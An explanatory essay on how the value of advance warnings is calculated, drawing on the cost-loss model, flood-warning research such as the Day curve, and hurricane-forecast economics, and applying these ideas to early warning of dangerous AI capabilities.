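# How much advance warning of dangerous AI capabilities is worth

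## How the value of a warning is calculated

Some abilities of artificial intelligence (AI) systems could do serious harm if misused, such as breaking into computer networks without human help or guiding a novice through making a pathogen. AI companies, governments and outside research groups try to learn of such abilities before they spread. A capability forecast predicts when AI systems will be able to do something, while a dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an existing model already can. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the abilities that concern evaluators include cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear knowledge, as well as psychological manipulation, deception, AI research and unconstrained autonomy.

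Much of the case for this work is that it gives early warning. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a safety framework in which one developer calls early warning signs of hazardous capabilities "crucial to mitigating systemic risk". What does society gain by learning of a dangerous AI capability some months early?

Advance warning of a dangerous AI capability is valuable only if somebody uses the time to prepare, for example by repairing software or stocking medicines, and if that work prevents more harm than it costs. Meteorologists and decision theorists have spent about a century quantifying this, mostly for rain, frost and ice, and their method applies to any hazard people can prepare for.

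### The terms of a warning

Lead time is the time between a usable warning and the moment the harm can begin. In *From trends to optimized forecasts*, Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues (2026) study warnings of tipping points, which are abrupt and often irreversible changes in systems such as ice sheets and ocean currents. They compare the lead time with the time people need to reach a decision and the time the action needs to take effect. If a government has six months' notice but needs four months to decide and three more for its action to take effect, the warning is effectively useless because the harm can begin a month before the action works.

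Avoidable loss is the part of a loss that timely protective action could prevent. It is usually smaller than the whole loss. For example, an evacuation saves people but not their houses.

Three further terms describe how accurate a warning system is. JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, a guide by an international working group of meteorologists, has a made-up year of rain forecasts that shows how they differ. The hit rate is the share of events that a warning preceded. Rain fell on 105 days and the forecasters had predicted it on 82 of them, so the hit rate was 78 percent. The false-alarm rate is the share of occasions without an event on which the forecasters gave a warning. They predicted rain on 38 of the 260 dry days, so this rate was 15 percent. The false-alarm ratio is the share of warnings that no event followed. The forecasters predicted rain 120 times in all and were wrong 38 times,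 so this ratio was 32 percent.

Even specialists confuse the false-alarm ratio with the false-alarm rate. The ratio is the share of warnings that are false, and the rate is the share of occasions without an event on which a warning was given. Barnes, Gruntfest and colleagues (2007) reported a "false alarm rate" of 0.76 for American tornado warnings in 2003, but this figure was the ratio, meaning that about three in four warnings were not followed by a tornado. Their correction, *False Alarm Rate or False Alarm Ratio?* (2009), surveyed 26 journal articles that used the terms and found that 10 departed from the accepted definitions.

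The gap becomes very large for rare events. Suppose a disaster occurs on one occasion in a thousand, and a warning system catches every disaster but gives a false alarm on 1 percent of the quiet occasions. It will issue about ten false warnings for each true one, a false-alarm ratio of 91 percent. Critics can fairly complain that most of its warnings are false, even though its operators are also right that it errs on only about 1 percent of all occasions.

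For AI, an occasion might be the release of a new model, and an event might be a release that leads to serious harm among people who have not prepared. Both accuracy rates are hard to measure here. The *Singapore Consensus* describes most AI risk evaluations as biased toward underestimating the worst case, which would lower the hit rate. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that outside evaluators often get limited access to the model and little time with it. Du Plessis and colleagues point out that a record of disasters alone gives no information about false alarms. An analyst who looks back only at events that happened will find warning signs before many of them, but will not learn how often the same signs appeared and nothing followed.

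The last term is the response rate: the probability that people who receive a warning take the protective action.

### The cost-loss model

The standard way to value a forecast is the cost-loss model. Wilks, in *Probability Forecasting, Quantitative Decision Modeling, and the Economic Value of Forecasts*, traces it to 1922 papers by Anders Ångström and E. G. Bilham and to a 1950 version by Thompson. The meteorologist Allan Murphy later did much to develop it, and he and Richard Katz edited a book on the subject, *Economic Value of Weather and Climate Forecasts*. Forecasters still use the model. *MW-Nowcast* (2026), which presents a system for predicting extreme rain up to six hours ahead, applies it to judge whether the predictions would save users money. Wilks quotes Murphy's summary of the idea, "weather forecasts possess no intrinsic value in an economic sense"; they gain economic value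 by changing what people do.

Richardson derives the model in *Predictability and economic value* for somebody who faces a recurring hazard, such as ice on a road. Let p be the probability of the event, C the cost of protecting against it, and A the avoidable loss. Without a warning, a person can either protect every time, which costs C on each occasion, or never protect, which costs A whenever the event occurs, or pA on average. A sensible person picks the cheaper policy, so the expected cost without a warning is the smaller of C and pA. Losses that protection could not have prevented are the same under both policies, so they don't affect the comparison.

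With a perfect warning, people would protect on exactly those occasions when the event was coming, at an expected cost of pC. Real warnings have a hit rate H below 1 and a false-alarm rate F above 0. If people protect whenever they hear a warning and at no other time, the expected cost is

pHC + p(1 − H)A + (1 − p)FC

The value of a warning is the expected cost without it minus the expected cost with it. The cost with it includes protection before events the warning system caught, losses from events it missed, and protection after false alarms. When there is no warning and no event, the cost is zero.

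An event might have a probability of 0.1, an avoidable loss of 100 and a protection cost of 20, in any suitable unit. Protecting every time would cost 20 and never protecting would lose 10 on average, so the best policy without a warning is not to protect.

| Situation | Expected cost | Value of the warning |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 10 | – |
| Perfect warning | 2 | 8 |
| Hit rate 0.8, false-alarm rate 0.1 | 5.4 | 4.6 |
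| The same warning, heeded half the time | 7.7 | 2.3 |

In the third row, the expected cost of 5.4 consists of 1.6 for protection before real events, 2 for missed events and 1.8 for false alarms. Although 53 percent of these warnings are false, the system still provides more than half the value of a perfect one. In the last row, people ignore every second warning, and when they do, the expected cost is 10 again.

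In the last row, cutting the response rate from 100 to 50 percent reduces the warning's value as much as cutting the hit rate from 80 to about 51 percent. The accuracy of a warning and people's willingness to act on it multiply each other, but effort tends to go into accuracy. *Assessing the real-world economic value of weather forecasts under compounding extremes* extends the model so that users' trust falls after repeated false alarms. Under that assumption, forecasters who warn more often to miss fewer events may lower the response rate and make their service less valuable.

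If the forecast is a probability, protection is worthwhile when that probability exceeds C/A. In the example the threshold is 20 percent. The probability is 10 percent before any warning and 47 percent after one, so the warning changes the decision. The thresholds Richardson collects from practice are low: 3 percent for raisin growers drying their crop, 2 to 5 percent for orchardists, and 12.5 percent for gritting winter roads. When protection costs little compared with the loss, people should act even on warnings that will usually turn out to be wrong.

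The same warning is worth different amounts to different people, and someone who follows it blindly can end up worse off than with no warning. With the warning in the third row, if protection costs 60, following the warning brings the expected cost to 12.2, compared with 10 for doing nothing. If protection costs 2, following the same warning has an expected cost of 2.34, compared with 2 for protecting every time. Du Plessis and colleagues argue that if an action costs nothing and can only help, people should take it, and no warning is needed. Some preparation for AI risks, such as fixing known software flaws, may be of that kind, in which case a forecast adds little to the case for doing it.

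Richardson found the same pattern in real forecasts. For five-day predictions of rain over the northern hemisphere, users whose cost was about 0.3 of their loss got up to 40 percent of the value of perfect forecasts, while users with ratios below 0.2 or above 0.6 got none. A user can get at most a fraction H − F of the value of perfect forecasts, and only users whose ratio C/A equals p get that much.

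Wilks concludes that a forecaster who gives only a yes-or-no warning in effect decides for people whose costs the forecaster does not know. In his example, the event happens 30 percent of the time. A forecaster who warns whenever the probability reaches 30 percent has a hit rate of 88 percent and a false-alarm rate of 27 percent. Raising the threshold to 50 percent lowers those rates to 71 and 13 percent. Neither threshold is right for everyone. An AI company that announces only whether a model has crossed its danger threshold likewise decides for hospitals, banks and governments. If it published a probability instead, each of them could apply its own threshold.

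Some of the model's simplifications are harmless. Richardson shows that the results still hold when protection is only partial, provided A stands for the loss that protection can prevent. They also hold when people dislike large losses more than the averages imply, though such people should act at lower probabilities than C/A. This adjustment is relevant when the possible loss is a catastrophe.

A harder problem is that the formula needs values of H and F from a long record. CAWCR, an Australian centre for weather and climate research, cautions that forecasts may be worth less in practice than their past performance suggests if conditions change or the past sample was small. Rain forecasters have thousands of days to count, while AI evaluators have a few dozen important model releases, each with different abilities from the last. For AI, the formula is best used to find out which assumptions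 an estimate depends on.

### What lead time adds, and what it costs

Lead time affects a warning's value indirectly, by changing the other quantities in the formula. With more time, people can prevent more of the loss, so A rises. Below some minimum lead time, A is zero. More time also lets people avoid overtime and emergency prices, so C falls. *A Weather Foundation Model for the Power Grid* (2025) values forecasts of ice by whether they help an operator send out de-icing crews. A dispatch costs $50,000 and the avoidable loss is $400,000, so if the crews could prevent all of it, they should set out at any probability of ice above 12.5 percent. The calculation counts only forecasts that come early enough for the crews to reach the site. A later forecast may be more accurate, but it is useless because the crews can't get there in time.

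Against this, earlier warnings are usually less accurate. Jewson, Scher and Messori (2020), in *Decide Now or Wait for the Next Forecast?*, give the reason in a compact form. Think of two forecasts for Saturday, one from Thursday and one from Friday. If Friday's forecasters have made full use of what they know, Thursday's error is Friday's error plus whatever changed between the two forecasts, and the two parts are independent. Their variances therefore add:

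variance of Thursday's error = variance of Friday's error + variance of the change

If a temperature forecast made on Friday is typically off by 3 degrees and one made on Thursday for the same day by 5, the forecast typically changes by 4 degrees overnight, since 5² = 3² + 4². Thursday's forecast is less accurate because it can't use information that arrives later. *Forecasting on the Accuracy-Timeliness Frontier* (2026) contains a related proof for predictions of a quantity over time. It shows that for any level of accuracy a forecaster will accept, there is a maximum lead over the standard forecast, and that a longer lead requires giving up more accuracy.

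Invented numbers show how the two effects combine. Keep the probability of the event at 0.1 and compare three warnings of the same hazard.

| Warning | Avoidable loss | Cost of protection | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late | 50 | 30 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Middle | 100 | 20 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 4.6 |
| Early | 120 | 15 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.9 |

The late warning is the most accurate but the least valuable, because by then people can do little. The early warning would allow the best protection at the lowest cost, but it misses half the events and sends people out needlessly on a quarter of the occasions when no event follows. With other numbers, the early warning would be the most valuable. Neither accuracy nor earliness alone determines a warning's value.

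A warning's timing also has to be precise enough to act on. *Learning forecasts of rare stratospheric transitions from short simulations* (2021) gives the example of a June forecast that it will snow in Minnesota next winter. The forecast is early and certain, but too vague about timing for a road crew to use. A prediction that AI systems will sooner or later be able to design dangerous pathogens has the same problem unless it includes a date. The paper also found that high probability and long lead time sometimes occurred together in its simulations of the upper atmosphere, so the trade-off between them holds on average but has exceptions. It recommends basing alarms on both.

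Someone who receives an early warning can wait before deciding, and that option has a value of its own. Jewson and colleagues add a second decision date to the cost-loss model. Suppose the early forecast gives a 30 percent probability of losing 100, and protection costs 20 now or 40 later. The simple rule recommends acting now, because the probability exceeds the ratio of cost to loss, which is 20 percent. But suppose the next forecast will put the probability at either 80 percent (with a chance of one in three) or 5 percent. Someone who waits will pay 40 for protection if the forecast rises to 80 percent, and otherwise run a 5 percent risk of losing 100. The expected cost of waiting is 16.7, which is less than the 20 it costs to act now. If late protection cost 60 instead, waiting would cost 23.3 on average, and it would be better to act at once. The decision depends on how much the next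 forecast is likely to add and how fast the cost of protection is rising. *Probabilistic Modeling versus Robust Optimization* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for disaster relief: planners should decide when to send supplies based on how forecast accuracy improves as a storm approaches, rather than on a single forecast.

Forecasters have their own reason to delay warnings. *A scoring framework for tiered warnings and multicategorical forecasts* (2021) describes a service that can warn a day early or at the standard time, and treats withdrawing an early warning as fifteen times as bad as warning only at the standard time. With a penalty that large, the service should require more confidence for an early warning than for a standard one, but early forecasts are the hardest to be confident in. An institution that fears embarrassment will tend to warn late, even when the public would benefit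 from hearing an uncertain warning sooner.

### When a warning can do harm

I. J. Good proved in 1967 that a rational person never expects to lose by looking at free evidence before making a decision. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds forerunners of the proof in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson. The result holds because a person who sees the evidence can choose the best action for each finding, while a person who doesn't must choose the one action that is best on average across all possible findings. The person who sees the evidence could still choose that same action whatever the finding, so looking cannot be worse on average than not looking.

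The warning did harm when protection cost 60 because the person followed it. A warning raises the probability of the event to 47 percent, but at that price protection is worth buying only above 60 percent. A person who compares the two numbers will not buy protection, and the warning will do no harm. A free warning never has negative value for a single decision-maker who understands it and can ignore it.

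Each condition in that sentence can fail. Warnings take time and attention, so they are seldom entirely free. According to Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, the lore among Bayesians, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief, is that every supposed exception to Good's result is really a case in which learning is not free. Bradley and Steele's *Can free evidence be bad?* finds an exception even when evidence is free. Good assumed that people hold exact probabilities. When someone can only say that the chance of an event lies between 1 and 20 percent, for example, the theorem fails under the plausible existing theories of how such a person should decide. Beliefs about AI risks are often this vague.

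Other failures arise because a public warning reaches many people at once. One is named after the economist Jack Hirshleifer, whose classic paper *The Private and Social Value of Information* (1971) examined the gap between private and social benefit. Two farmers who know that one of them will lose the harvest, but not which one, would both gladly agree to share whatever survives. If an accurate forecast shows which farm will fail before they sign, the other farmer has no reason to agree, and both lose the chance to insure themselves. An early public warning about AI-assisted cyberattacks could similarly lead insurers to stop offering cover to the most exposed firms before those firms had bought it. Du Plessis and colleagues mention a related effect in financial markets, where news of a coming collapse can cause losses well before the collapse itself.

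Good's proof also assumes that looking at the evidence does not change the event. This holds for storms, but human attackers may respond to a published warning. A detailed public report that a model can find a certain kind of software flaw informs criminals as well as the people who maintain the software. In the worked example, suppose the warning system keeps its hit rate of 0.8 and false-alarm rate of 0.1, but its publications make the harmful event more likely. The expected cost with the warning was 5.4 when the event had a probability of 10 percent. If publication raises that probability above about 24 percent, the expected cost exceeds 10, which was the cost without a warning.

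## Floods: where the "24 hours cuts damage by 30 percent" figure comes from

The best-known relation between hours of warning and damage comes from engineers' work on floods, which, unlike human attackers, do not respond to a published warning. In its 2019 report *Adapt Now*, the Global Commission on Adaptation, an international panel on preparing for climate change, said that 24 hours' warning of a coming storm or heat wave can cut the damage by 30 percent. United Nations bodies later applied the figure to hazardous events in general, and the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) was still using it in 2025. The figure originated in the flood research, in a simulation of American householders moving their furniture out of reach of the Susquehanna River.

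### What Harold Day calculated

*Flood Warning Benefit Evaluation* (Day, 1970) estimated for the US Weather Bureau how much flood damage warnings could prevent in homes along the Susquehanna and its tributaries, in New York, Pennsylvania and Maryland. The Army Corps of Engineers had already surveyed about 60,000 buildings there, most of them single-family houses. It had sorted the houses into 210 types and estimated the damage to each type at every depth of water, assuming no warning. Day then subtracted the damage to things people could have moved. He assumed that every household would move everything movable with more than 24 hours of warning, but only part of it with 12 to 24 hours.

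Without warning, the expected damage to homes was $3.04 million a year. The longer warning reduced this by $918,000 (30 percent), and the shorter one by $678,000 (22 percent).

Warning can save only what people can move, which excludes the building itself. In the Corps's worksheet for a one-storey house with a basement, water three feet above the first floor causes $14,655 of damage, of which $6,750 is to the structure. Moving the rest takes time. Day estimated that putting such a house back in order took 22.5 hours of work and that clearing it beforehand cost three-quarters as much, which implies about 17 hours of work, or about 8.5 hours for two adults. People with less time can rescue the most valuable things first, so the early hours of warning save the most, and extra hours save nothing once everything movable is out.

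Engineers call this relation the Day curve. The reduction in damage is about 10 percent with four hours of warning, 22 percent with twelve, and roughly 30 percent with 24, and it levels off just below 35 percent at around 36 hours. The curve is not among the twelve figures in Day's memorandum and may come from his other work with the same model.

The percentages come from a detailed inventory, but the warning times attached to them are less precise. Day tested only two lengths of warning, and his abstract gives about the same saving for 6 to 12 hours as the body of the memorandum gives for 12 to 24. *Flood Damage Reduction Potential of River Forecast Services* (Day and Lee, 1976) repeated the exercise for the Connecticut River. It put the saving at 26 percent with 6 to 8 hours of warning and 36 percent with 12 to 24, according to *Economic Value of Flood Forecasts and Early Warning Systems*,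 a 2024 review of 66 studies.

Individual towns also differed widely from the basin-wide average. Along Paxton Creek in Harrisburg, where most of the houses stood low on the flood plain, the longer warning prevented half the damage. In Carbondale it prevented none, because floods there mostly seeped into basements and residents had already moved many of their belongings out for good. Acting on a warning would still have cost the town's households $3,000 a year.

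Moving furniture out of houses and back in cost $173,000 a year across the basin, which reduces the saving from 30 percent to about 25 percent. Day left out shops, factories, cars and deaths, so his estimate does not cover the full value of the warning service.

Engineers who used the curve for planning treated it as an upper limit. In a 1996 technical letter, *ETL 1110-2-540*, the US Army Corps of Engineers (USACE) told planners to compare their estimates of a flood warning system's benefits with the maximum on the curve. The Corps called the curve generic and advised planners to draw one for their own site if they could.

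### How the figures spread

The curve probably reached people working on climate adaptation through a World Bank working paper, Hallegatte (2012), *A Cost Effective Solution to Reduce Disaster Losses in Developing Countries*, which estimated the value of better weather services and warnings for poor countries. Hallegatte reproduced Day's curve as evidence that timing matters, but did not use it in his calculations. He worked out a low and a high case for Europe, where floods cost about €4 billion a year. In the low case, forecasters predict half of all floods and warnings cut the damage from those floods by 10 percent, which saves €200 million a year. In the high case, they predict three-quarters of floods and warnings cut the damage by half, which saves €1.5 billion.

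The high case relies on Hallegatte's misreading of Carsell and colleagues (2004) as showing that 48 hours of warning can reduce overall flood damage by more than half. Carsell's team had asked 11 American experts how much damage to household contents people could avoid, and their average estimate with 48 hours of warning was 49 percent. British guidance puts contents at about half of household flood damage. On that basis, the overall saving would be nearer 25 percent, and the high case would fall to about €750 million.

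Hallegatte applied the same 10 and 50 percent to windstorms, reasoning that people would take the same kinds of action. He then scaled the European results to developing countries by the size of their economies, making an assumption about how much to allow for the warnings they already had. The calculation assigns no cost to false alarms. His yearly totals for developing countries, in billions of dollars, were as follows.

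| Benefit | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Damage to property avoided in disasters | 0.3 | 2 |
| 23,000 lives saved | 0.7 | 3.5 |
| Other economic gains | 3 | 30 |
| Total, as he rounded it | 4 | 36 |

He put the cost at about $1 billion a year, so the return was between 4 and 36 times the cost.

*Adapt Now* claimed that early warning systems save lives and assets worth at least ten times their cost, which UN officials often shorten to a tenfold return. It also claimed that developing countries would lose between $3 billion and $16 billion less each year if $800 million went into these systems, a return of about 4 to 20 times. Hallegatte's paper is the obvious place to look for the basis of both claims, but its figures differ and measure different things. It puts avoided damage and saved lives together at between $1 billion and $5.5 billion. Most of its total comes from everyday gains, such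 as farmers and energy companies using good forecasts to plan better, which would exist even in a year without disasters.

Hallegatte's numbers do not show that the investment pays for itself on property alone, let alone returns ten times its cost. Counting the lives saved could change that. He followed the guidelines of the Copenhagen Consensus, a project that ranks ways of spending aid money. They imply a value of $35,000 to $175,000 per life, whereas French transport planners used €1 million. At the French value, saving 23,000 lives a year would be worth €23 billion a year, and the return would pass tenfold without counting any property. A tenfold return is therefore defensible for a country where warnings would save many lives, but it depends on how many lives they save and what value the analyst gives them, and does not follow from the Day curve.

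### Who hears the warning, and who acts

Day knew it was optimistic to assume that everybody would respond, so for four cities he also estimated the saving if only a quarter to three-quarters of households did. He assumed the highest response in the low-lying houses that flood most often. The saving in those cities fell from 34 percent of the damage to 22 percent.

Later researchers replaced such assumptions with surveys. Parker (1991) surveyed more than 1,200 British property owners affected by floods. In 55 percent of households somebody was available to receive a warning, 75 percent of those households were able to respond, and 70 percent of those that were able responded effectively. Multiplying these rates gives 29 percent of households responding effectively.

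A later British survey of 341 flooded residents also asked what people had managed to save. Only 38 percent had received a warning of any kind. Those with less than eight hours' notice prevented 55 percent of the possible damage to their movable belongings, and those with more than eight hours prevented 71 percent. But most households without a warning had acted too, and they prevented 45 percent. *Economic Value of Flood Forecasts and Early Warning Systems* reports these results along with guidance that movable belongings make up about 21 percent of household flood damage in Britain. If so, preventing 71 percent of the damage to belongings would reduce total household damage by about 15 percent.

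| Assumption, added to those above it | Household damage that warnings prevent |
|---|---|
| Everyone gets a warning and saves everything movable | 21% |
| Only 38 percent of households get one | 8% |
| Those households save 55 to 71 percent of what is movable | 4–6% |
| They would have saved 45 percent without a warning | 1–2% |

The figure in the last row is rough, because households with and without a warning may have differed in other ways. The figure in the row above it is consistent with another British estimate, by Tapsell and colleagues (2008), that warnings and the actions that followed reduced flood costs by 6 percent.

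The most careful attempt to isolate the effect of a warning is Kreibich, Hudson and Merz (2021), *Knowing What to Do Substantially Improves the Effectiveness of Flood Early Warning*, which used telephone interviews with 4,468 households in Germany that had lost money in six floods between 2002 and 2013. It used five matching methods to compare the losses of warned and unwarned households with similar water depth, flood duration, experience, precautions and other characteristics. Matching was necessary because warned households may also have faced deeper water or had more experience of floods, which would distort a plain comparison.

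On average, households with at least one hour of warning did not lose less than similar households without it. Useful information in the warning made no measurable difference. Losses were lower only among people who had at least an hour's warning and said they had known what to do. They lost about €3,800 less on household contents, against a sample average of €17,000. They also lost about €10,000 less on the building, against an average of €48,000, but this result was statistically significant with only three of the five methods.

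Those savings come to about a fifth, not far below Day's figure, but only people who knew how to respond made them. The study may overstate the savings, because people judged after the flood whether they had known what to do, and those who said yes may have been more capable in ways that the matching missed. It may also understate them, because the interviewers spoke only to households that had suffered a loss, which left out anyone who had saved everything.

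Kreibich and colleagues also found that people who had already taken many precautions, such as flood-proofing a heating system, were 29 percentage points more likely to know what to do. The value of the warning thus depended partly on work people had done long before it came.

Household figures can also understate the savings for businesses. Smith (1981) estimated that in a flood in the Australian town of Lismore, residents had prevented 48 percent of the possible damage, shops and offices 77 percent, and industrial firms 94 percent. Lismore floods often and had well-practised procedures, and Smith regarded these as best cases. On the Jamuna flood plain in Bangladesh, a 2018 survey by the research institute RTI International found that only 11 percent of households had received advance warning. It estimated that three to eight days' notice, which is longer than Lismore had, would prevent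 about 6 percent of the damage.

### The European flood forecasts

The largest estimated return in this literature comes from a valuation of the European Flood Awareness System, which forecasts floods across national borders. Pappenberger and colleagues (2015) combined its forecasts with existing data on flood costs and estimates of the damage people could avoid after a warning. Their main estimate was a benefit of about €400 for every euro invested.

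That is the top of a wide range. DAREFFORT, a project on flood forecasting in the Danube basin, reports their result as €159 per euro, rising to €202 or €409 if the forecasts improve. It gives the total benefit as 20 trillion euros over 20 years, which must be a mistake, since Europe's floods cost about €4 billion a year. Twenty billion is more plausible, though even that would mean preventing about a quarter of Europe's flood losses. Kreibich and colleagues give the full range as €4 to €409. They add that most of the uncertainty is in the estimate of avoided damage, because people may respond to a warning in many ways.

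The system is a good investment even at the bottom of the range, so the study supports paying for it. But the study is little help in estimating what a flood warning is worth, because the answer varies a hundredfold with assumptions about how people behave. The German and British surveys suggest that it is easy to make those assumptions too optimistic.

### Why one number will not do

The 30 percent figure is an estimate of how much household flood damage people could prevent if they all heard the warning, all acted on it, and had time to move everything movable. In the terms of the cost-loss model, Day estimated the avoidable loss and set the response rate at 100 percent. Anyone using the figure elsewhere has to replace each of those conditions. For example, the avoidable loss from a heat wave or a storm doesn't depend on how much furniture a family can move.

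The diminishing returns to longer warning are more likely to apply to AI than the exact percentages are. The experts Carsell's team consulted thought people could avoid 24 percent of damage to building contents with 6 hours of warning, 39 percent with 12 and 49 percent with 48. Going from 6 to 12 hours added 15 percentage points, while going from 12 to 48 added only 10. Verkade and Werner (2011) found that, for a river in Glasgow, the value of warning did not rise steadily as lead time grew from one hour to six, because it also depended on how uncertain the forecasts were.

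But the curve flattens only for a given set of actions. Another day doesn't help a family that has already emptied its house, but several years' notice lets a town decide not to build on the flood plain. Alfonso and colleagues (2016) valued long-range flood predictions for the French town of Barcelonnette by whether they would change decisions about where to build. The predictions were worth most for land where flooding was uncertain and a wrong decision would be expensive.

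## Hurricanes: what better forecasts have saved

Researchers estimating the value of flood warnings usually have to assume how people will respond to them. For American hurricanes, the economists Molina and Rudik instead estimate the value of forecasts from the damage itself. In *The Social Value of Hurricane Forecasts* (2024, last revised February 2026), they estimate that faster progress in forecasting since 2007 has cut the total cost of hurricanes by 19 percent, or about $2 billion per storm.

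That progress followed the hurricanes of 2004 and 2005, which killed at least 5,200 people and did $229 billion of damage. Congress responded by ordering the federal weather agency to set up a Hurricane Forecast Improvement Project. Forecasters had been getting steadily better at predicting a hurricane's path, but had barely improved at predicting the strength of its winds. The average error in wind forecasts one to three days ahead fell by 0.4 percent a year before 2007, and has fallen by 3 percent a year since.

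### What forecast errors reveal

Molina and Rudik studied all 31 hurricanes that reached the US mainland between 2005 and 2022, county by county. They reconstructed the official forecasts for one, two and three days before landfall and averaged them. Each official forecast comes with 1,000 simulated versions of the storm, so they also knew how certain the forecasters were. They combined the forecasts with records of federal emergency spending, property and crop damage, and deaths, valuing each death at $9.39 million.

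Forecasters make larger errors on stronger hurricanes, which also do more damage. To separate the effect of forecast errors from that of storm strength, Molina and Rudik compare places that experienced the same wind and rain. Suppose winds of 40 metres per second (about 90 mph) hit two similar counties, and forecasters had predicted 40 for the first and 30 for the second. If the second county suffers more damage, the likely reason is that people there prepared less. The comparison also accounts for lasting differences between counties, such as elevation, and for differences between states in the same storm, such as how their governments handled the emergency.

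Officials respond to the forecasts. Counties where forecasters expected winds above 30 metres per second, close to hurricane force, got $36 million more in federal protective spending than counties where they expected almost no wind. Those where they expected 20 to 25 metres per second got only $4 million more. This money pays for evacuations, temporary levees, generators and police overtime. About 18 percent of it went to counties where the wind stayed below 20 metres per second and probably did little harm. This cost of false alarms was small, since protective spending on all 31 hurricanes came to about $8 billion, compared with $377 billion of damage.

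Underestimates were much more expensive. When forecasters underestimated the wind by 4 to 6 metres per second, a county suffered $47 million more damage than it would have with an accurate forecast. When they underestimated it by about 10, the extra damage was more than four times as large, at $220 million, or roughly $5,600 per resident, and the federal government spent another $20 million on recovery. Errors that large occur in fewer than 2 percent of cases, but they can place a storm two categories too low on the five-category scale that officials and the public use.

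Overestimates slightly reduced damage, presumably because people prepared more than they needed to. Molina and Rudik warn against exaggerating forecasts to reduce damage, because they did not measure what the needless precautions cost and because people may stop heeding forecasts that are always too high.

One objection is that hurricanes that strengthen suddenly before landfall both surprise forecasters and do more damage for reasons unrelated to preparation. For example, they might drive more seawater ashore, and the study has no data on this storm surge. In supplementary tests, Molina and Rudik let the effect of wind and rain differ between coastal and inland counties and between the two sides of a storm's path. The results barely changed, which weakens the objection but does not rule it out. The county wind speeds are also partly estimates, because a model calculates them from each storm's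 recorded path and peak strength.

### Valuing precautions that nobody recorded

These figures show what a bad forecast costs after the event. To value better forecasts, an economist also has to count what people spend on protecting themselves, but much of that is private, and there is no complete record of expenses such as plywood and lost workdays.

Molina and Rudik avoid this problem with the envelope theorem, a standard result in economics. Suppose people choose precautions that minimize their total expected cost. They will keep adding precautions until another dollar's worth saves only a dollar of expected damage. If forecasts then improve slightly, people will adjust their precautions, but the adjustments will cost about as much as they save. The change in total cost is therefore the same as the change in expected damage with precautions held fixed, which can be estimated from damage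 records.

The formula follows from the size of the errors. Let σ be the standard deviation of the forecast error, which measures its typical size, and let β be the extra damage and recovery spending for each unit of squared error. If forecasts are right on average, the mean squared error is σ², so errors add about βσ² to the expected cost. The saving per unit from a small reduction in σ is then

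2σβ

Molina and Rudik prove this for normally distributed errors. In counties with hurricane-force winds, they estimate β at $5.49 million. The average σ is 1.4 metres per second, so each metre per second of improvement is worth about $15.5 million per county per hurricane. In counties with weaker winds, they find no measurable value.

The assumption that people choose their precautions well is a strong one, given how many German flood victims said they had not known what to do. If people prepare too little, another dollar of preparation saves more than a dollar of damage. The supplementary tests show that the government spends more on protection when forecasts are more certain. If private households do the same, the formula understates the value of better forecasts if they usually prepare too little and overstates it if they usually prepare too much.

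For the 26 hurricanes after 2007, Molina and Rudik compared the forecasts' actual uncertainty with what it would have been if forecasts had kept improving at the old, slower rate. The difference was worth 19 percent of total costs, or $2 billion per hurricane. Statistical error in β alone gives a range from a little under $1 billion to a little over $3 billion.

Even the low end of that range, the saving from a single average hurricane, is about three times the $250 million that the improvement project spent between 2009 and 2019. The comparison somewhat overstates the project's value, because better satellites and other observations also improved forecasts, and other budgets presumably paid for some of these. But the estimate covers only the faster progress after 2007, so having hurricane forecasts at all must be worth much more.

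### Why $5 billion became $2 billion

In an earlier version of the paper, Molina and Rudik (2023) estimated the saving at $5 billion per hurricane, a figure that is still quoted. That version covered only 18 of the 29 hurricanes between 2005 and 2020. These were the storms that reached Category 3 or did at least $20 billion of damage, according to *The Value of Improving Hurricane Forecasts* (2024), a summary by NBER, the research bureau that published the paper. Skeptical Science, a website about climate research, attributes the later version's lower estimate to the addition of weaker storms.

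The added storms are only part of the reason. The damage recorded for the original storms also fell between the two versions, in many cases by about half. Katrina's, for example, fell from $215 billion to $111 billion. The averages below are calculated from the damage listed for each storm in the two versions.

| | 2023 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Hurricanes after 2007 | 14 | 26 |
| Average damage, all hurricanes after 2007 | $20.6 billion | $8.9 billion |
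| Average damage, the 14 hurricanes in both versions | $20.6 billion | $12.0 billion |
| Reduction in total cost | 19% | 19% |
| Saving per hurricane | $5 billion | $2 billion |

Most of the fall in average damage, from $20.6 billion to $12 billion, comes from new figures for the same storms. The rest comes from adding the weaker storms. The figures for the same storms may have changed because SHELDUS, the damage database, receives large corrections to past years.

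The new figures are not necessarily better. In 2023, Molina and Rudik found that their damage data closely matched a federal list of billion-dollar disasters, with $530 billion in their data and $596 billion on the list. The 2026 figures for the same 18 hurricanes total only about $311 billion. They may also count some losses twice. Four pairs of hurricanes that struck in the same month, such as Isaias and Laura in August 2020, have identical damage figures, probably because the database dates losses only by month.

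The 19 percent is therefore more reliable than either dollar figure. If every damage figure is too low by the same proportion, the dollar saving is also too low, but the percentage hardly changes.

### What an extra day is worth

The study's main limitation for judging early warnings is that it estimates the value of more accurate forecasts, not earlier ones. It averages the forecasts from the last three days before landfall, so it can't show whether people would have lost less if they had heard the same forecast a day sooner. Molina and Rudik leave that question to future research. A test that reveals a dangerous AI capability six months before it spreads is valuable mainly because it gives people time to prepare, so neither the 19 percent nor the $2 billion is an estimate of such a test's value.

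More accurate forecasts can allow earlier warnings. If a three-day forecast becomes as accurate as a two-day forecast used to be, an official who needs that much confidence before ordering an evacuation can order it a day earlier. Skeptical Science reports that errors in predicting a storm's path two or more days ahead have roughly halved since 2007, so part of the improvement may have reached the public as earlier warnings.

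Whether people act on a warning depends partly on the rules for federal emergency aid. Molina and Rudik found that only about 10 percent of emergency and disaster declarations came more than three days before landfall. Under a federal policy from 2007, a state could get an emergency declaration before landfall only if a major hurricane threatened it. A reliable ten-day forecast would be of limited use to a county that can't count on federal money until such a declaration is made.

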